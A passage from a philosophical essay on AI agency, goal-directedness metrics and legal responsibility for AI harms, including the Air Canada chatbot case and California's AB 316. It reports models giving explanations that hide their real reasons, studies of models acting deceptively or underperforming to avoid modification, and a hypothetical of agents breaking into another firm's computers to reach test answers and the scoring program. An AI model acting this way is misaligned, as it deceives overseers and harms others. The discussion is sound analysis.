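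The model may also write out its reasons, for instance that it is changing a line because that line runs twice. On Davidson's account, we have to ask whether this reason caused the change or only accompanied it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for a new question even when it was wrong, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those were early models, and people also give false accounts of why they did things. We can still check some reasons by experiment. If someone alters the test result that the model reads and the model then changes the code differently, we know that the result affected what it did.

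The desire that Davidson's account requires is harder to find. The firm wants correct invoices, but it isn't obvious that the model wants anything. An employee might not care about the invoices either, but he has his own reason for fixing them, such as keeping his job. Perhaps a model that works persistently towards a result wants it in some thin sense, as we might say a chess program wants to win. Then it would have its own reason, though one derived from its training and the firm's request.

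The system does best on guidance. It can cope with a missing file, an error message or a misleading comment in the code, even in a combination that may never have come up before. Someone who denies that a thermostat guides anything because it responds to only one quantity should probably accept that this system guides its work, but someone whose reason is that nothing is good or bad for a thermostat will most likely say the same about the language model.

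A language model can also pass the causal test, at least some of the time. Kenton and colleagues remark that we can easily tell people that their actions will have different effects, and we can tell a language model too. If the firm writes that the usual "save" command now deletes files, a good system will avoid that command. Its program hasn't changed, so it must already have been able to take such news into account. It gained that ability in training and doesn't need to be trained again to respond.

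### How far a system pursues the goal we give it

Researchers have begun to measure this sort of behaviour. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about a tenth. The researchers separately test how accurately the model measures a block when that is its only task, and use the result to calculate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building. Suppose that choosing blocks at random would give an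 average height of 15 centimetres, that the model should average 17 given how well it can measure, and that its towers actually average 16.5. Then GD = (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored less than 1 even with five or fewer blocks. The models often took too few measurements to tell which blocks were tallest, though they could estimate a height quite well when that was their only task. Encouraging them in the instructions helped only somewhat. The researchers also had models build a 15-block tower that fell down partway through, to see whether they would start again. Companies have released far more capable models since then, so these scores are weak evidence about present systems. Some models may also have tried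 as hard as they could but been unable to combine several tasks, which is a separate ability.

Even a perfect score would not show that a system acts. A thermostat that does everything it can to keep a room at 20 degrees would presumably score 1. A clerk thinking about his holiday would score lower on the filing his manager gave him, partly because he has goals of his own. The measure shows how fully a system uses its abilities for a given goal, which matters to anyone who relies on the system, but we need some other reason to say that it acts.

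We can't always tell from a system's good behaviour what goal it has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong goals may still be helpful because helping serves those goals. It cites research in which models behaved deceptively, or did worse than they could in tests, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. The same problem arose with the woman who had two reasons to resign, since her signature looks the same whichever reason moved her. One remedy is to examine what a model represents internally as well as what it does.

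### Saying that machines did it, and why

Investigators could face the same problem after something goes wrong. Suppose a company is testing a large group of AI agents, and some of them break into another firm's computers, which hold both the answers to the test and the program that scores it. The investigators conclude that the agents did it, and that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

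The investigators have attributed both an action and a motive to the agents. This is more than a manner of speaking, because the two possible motives would lead us to expect different behaviour. If the agents were trying to understand the scoring, they should have been less likely to break in had someone already explained it to them, whereas an explanation should have made less difference if they wanted the answers. Accepting the investigators' account doesn't require believing that the agents felt curious or that anything in them began without a cause.

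The example also shows why it matters where we draw an agent's boundaries. If the agents had sent one another messages and divided up the work, we could say that each of them broke in, or that the group did. We could also treat the agents as part of a larger system that included the company's test, as Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat together with its designers. These descriptions are compatible, though a lawyer and an engineer might care about different ones.

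This way of talking about machines is weak evidence that they act. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, 2007) reports a survey in which over two thousand people compared the mental abilities of characters including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot. Their answers varied along two main dimensions, experience (such as feeling pain or hunger) and what the paper calls agency (such as planning and self-control). They rated the robot as having almost no experience but moderate agency. So they were willing to separate the two, as Butlin does, though the robot's appearance and films they had seen may have influenced their answers.

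In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how people assign blame for crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car. People mostly blamed whichever one made a mistake, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the human driver. This might mean that people doubt a car can be at fault, or just that they expect more of a person. Either way, a manufacturer could escape some of the blame it deserves, even when nobody has claimed that the car is an agent.

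### Who answers for the harm

Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) recounts. In 2022 the chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because he had not applied before flying. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay him $812.02.

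California has since barred such arguments in civil cases. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't use the defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still raise other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether another person or entity was partly at fault. Business groups had worried that the bill would exclude such evidence, and according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for the state Senate, amendments in September clarified how the bill affected defences and evidence.

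The law may not change many verdicts. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which the defence had succeeded, and the law firm Baker Botts thinks the statute only makes explicit what courts were likely to decide anyway. But the law is philosophically interesting because it rules out the inference from "the machine did it by itself" to "so we are not responsible" without settling whether AI systems ever act.

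That inference would be bad even if some machines were full agents. It assumes that if one party did something, nobody else can be answerable for it. A man who trains his dog to attack people and then leaves the gate open is responsible if the dog bites someone. Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, and nobody concludes that the employees weren't acting. There is also a practical reason to hold a machine's makers and users responsible. Injured people would otherwise have no recourse, according to a letter from the University of San Diego (2025) in support of the bill.

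Denying that a machine acts doesn't settle who is at fault either. If a brake fails and a lorry rolls into a shop, the lorry hasn't acted in any interesting sense, but its manufacturer may have taken every reasonable precaution. Fault is harder to judge with learning machines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) notes that they can behave in ways their developers did not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame. Such developers are in the position of Turing's teacher, who is largely ignorant of what happens inside the machine he teaches. A company might still win by showing that it could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. But a man who lets a tiger loose can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't know whom it would bite, and a company can similarly foresee that a system it doesn't fully understand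 will sometimes do unexpected things.

In practice it may be difficult to find out who allowed an AI agent to do what it did. Suppose the agent repairing the invoices also deletes a customer's data. The firm may have worded its request carelessly, the developer may have given the system access it didn't need, or someone may have planted a false instruction in a file it read. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that if the usual designs leave a system's authority implicit in its instructions and don't record where its stored information came from, both problems will be much harder to fix later. Without such records, a court could be certain that the agent deleted the data and still be unable to tell whose fault it was.
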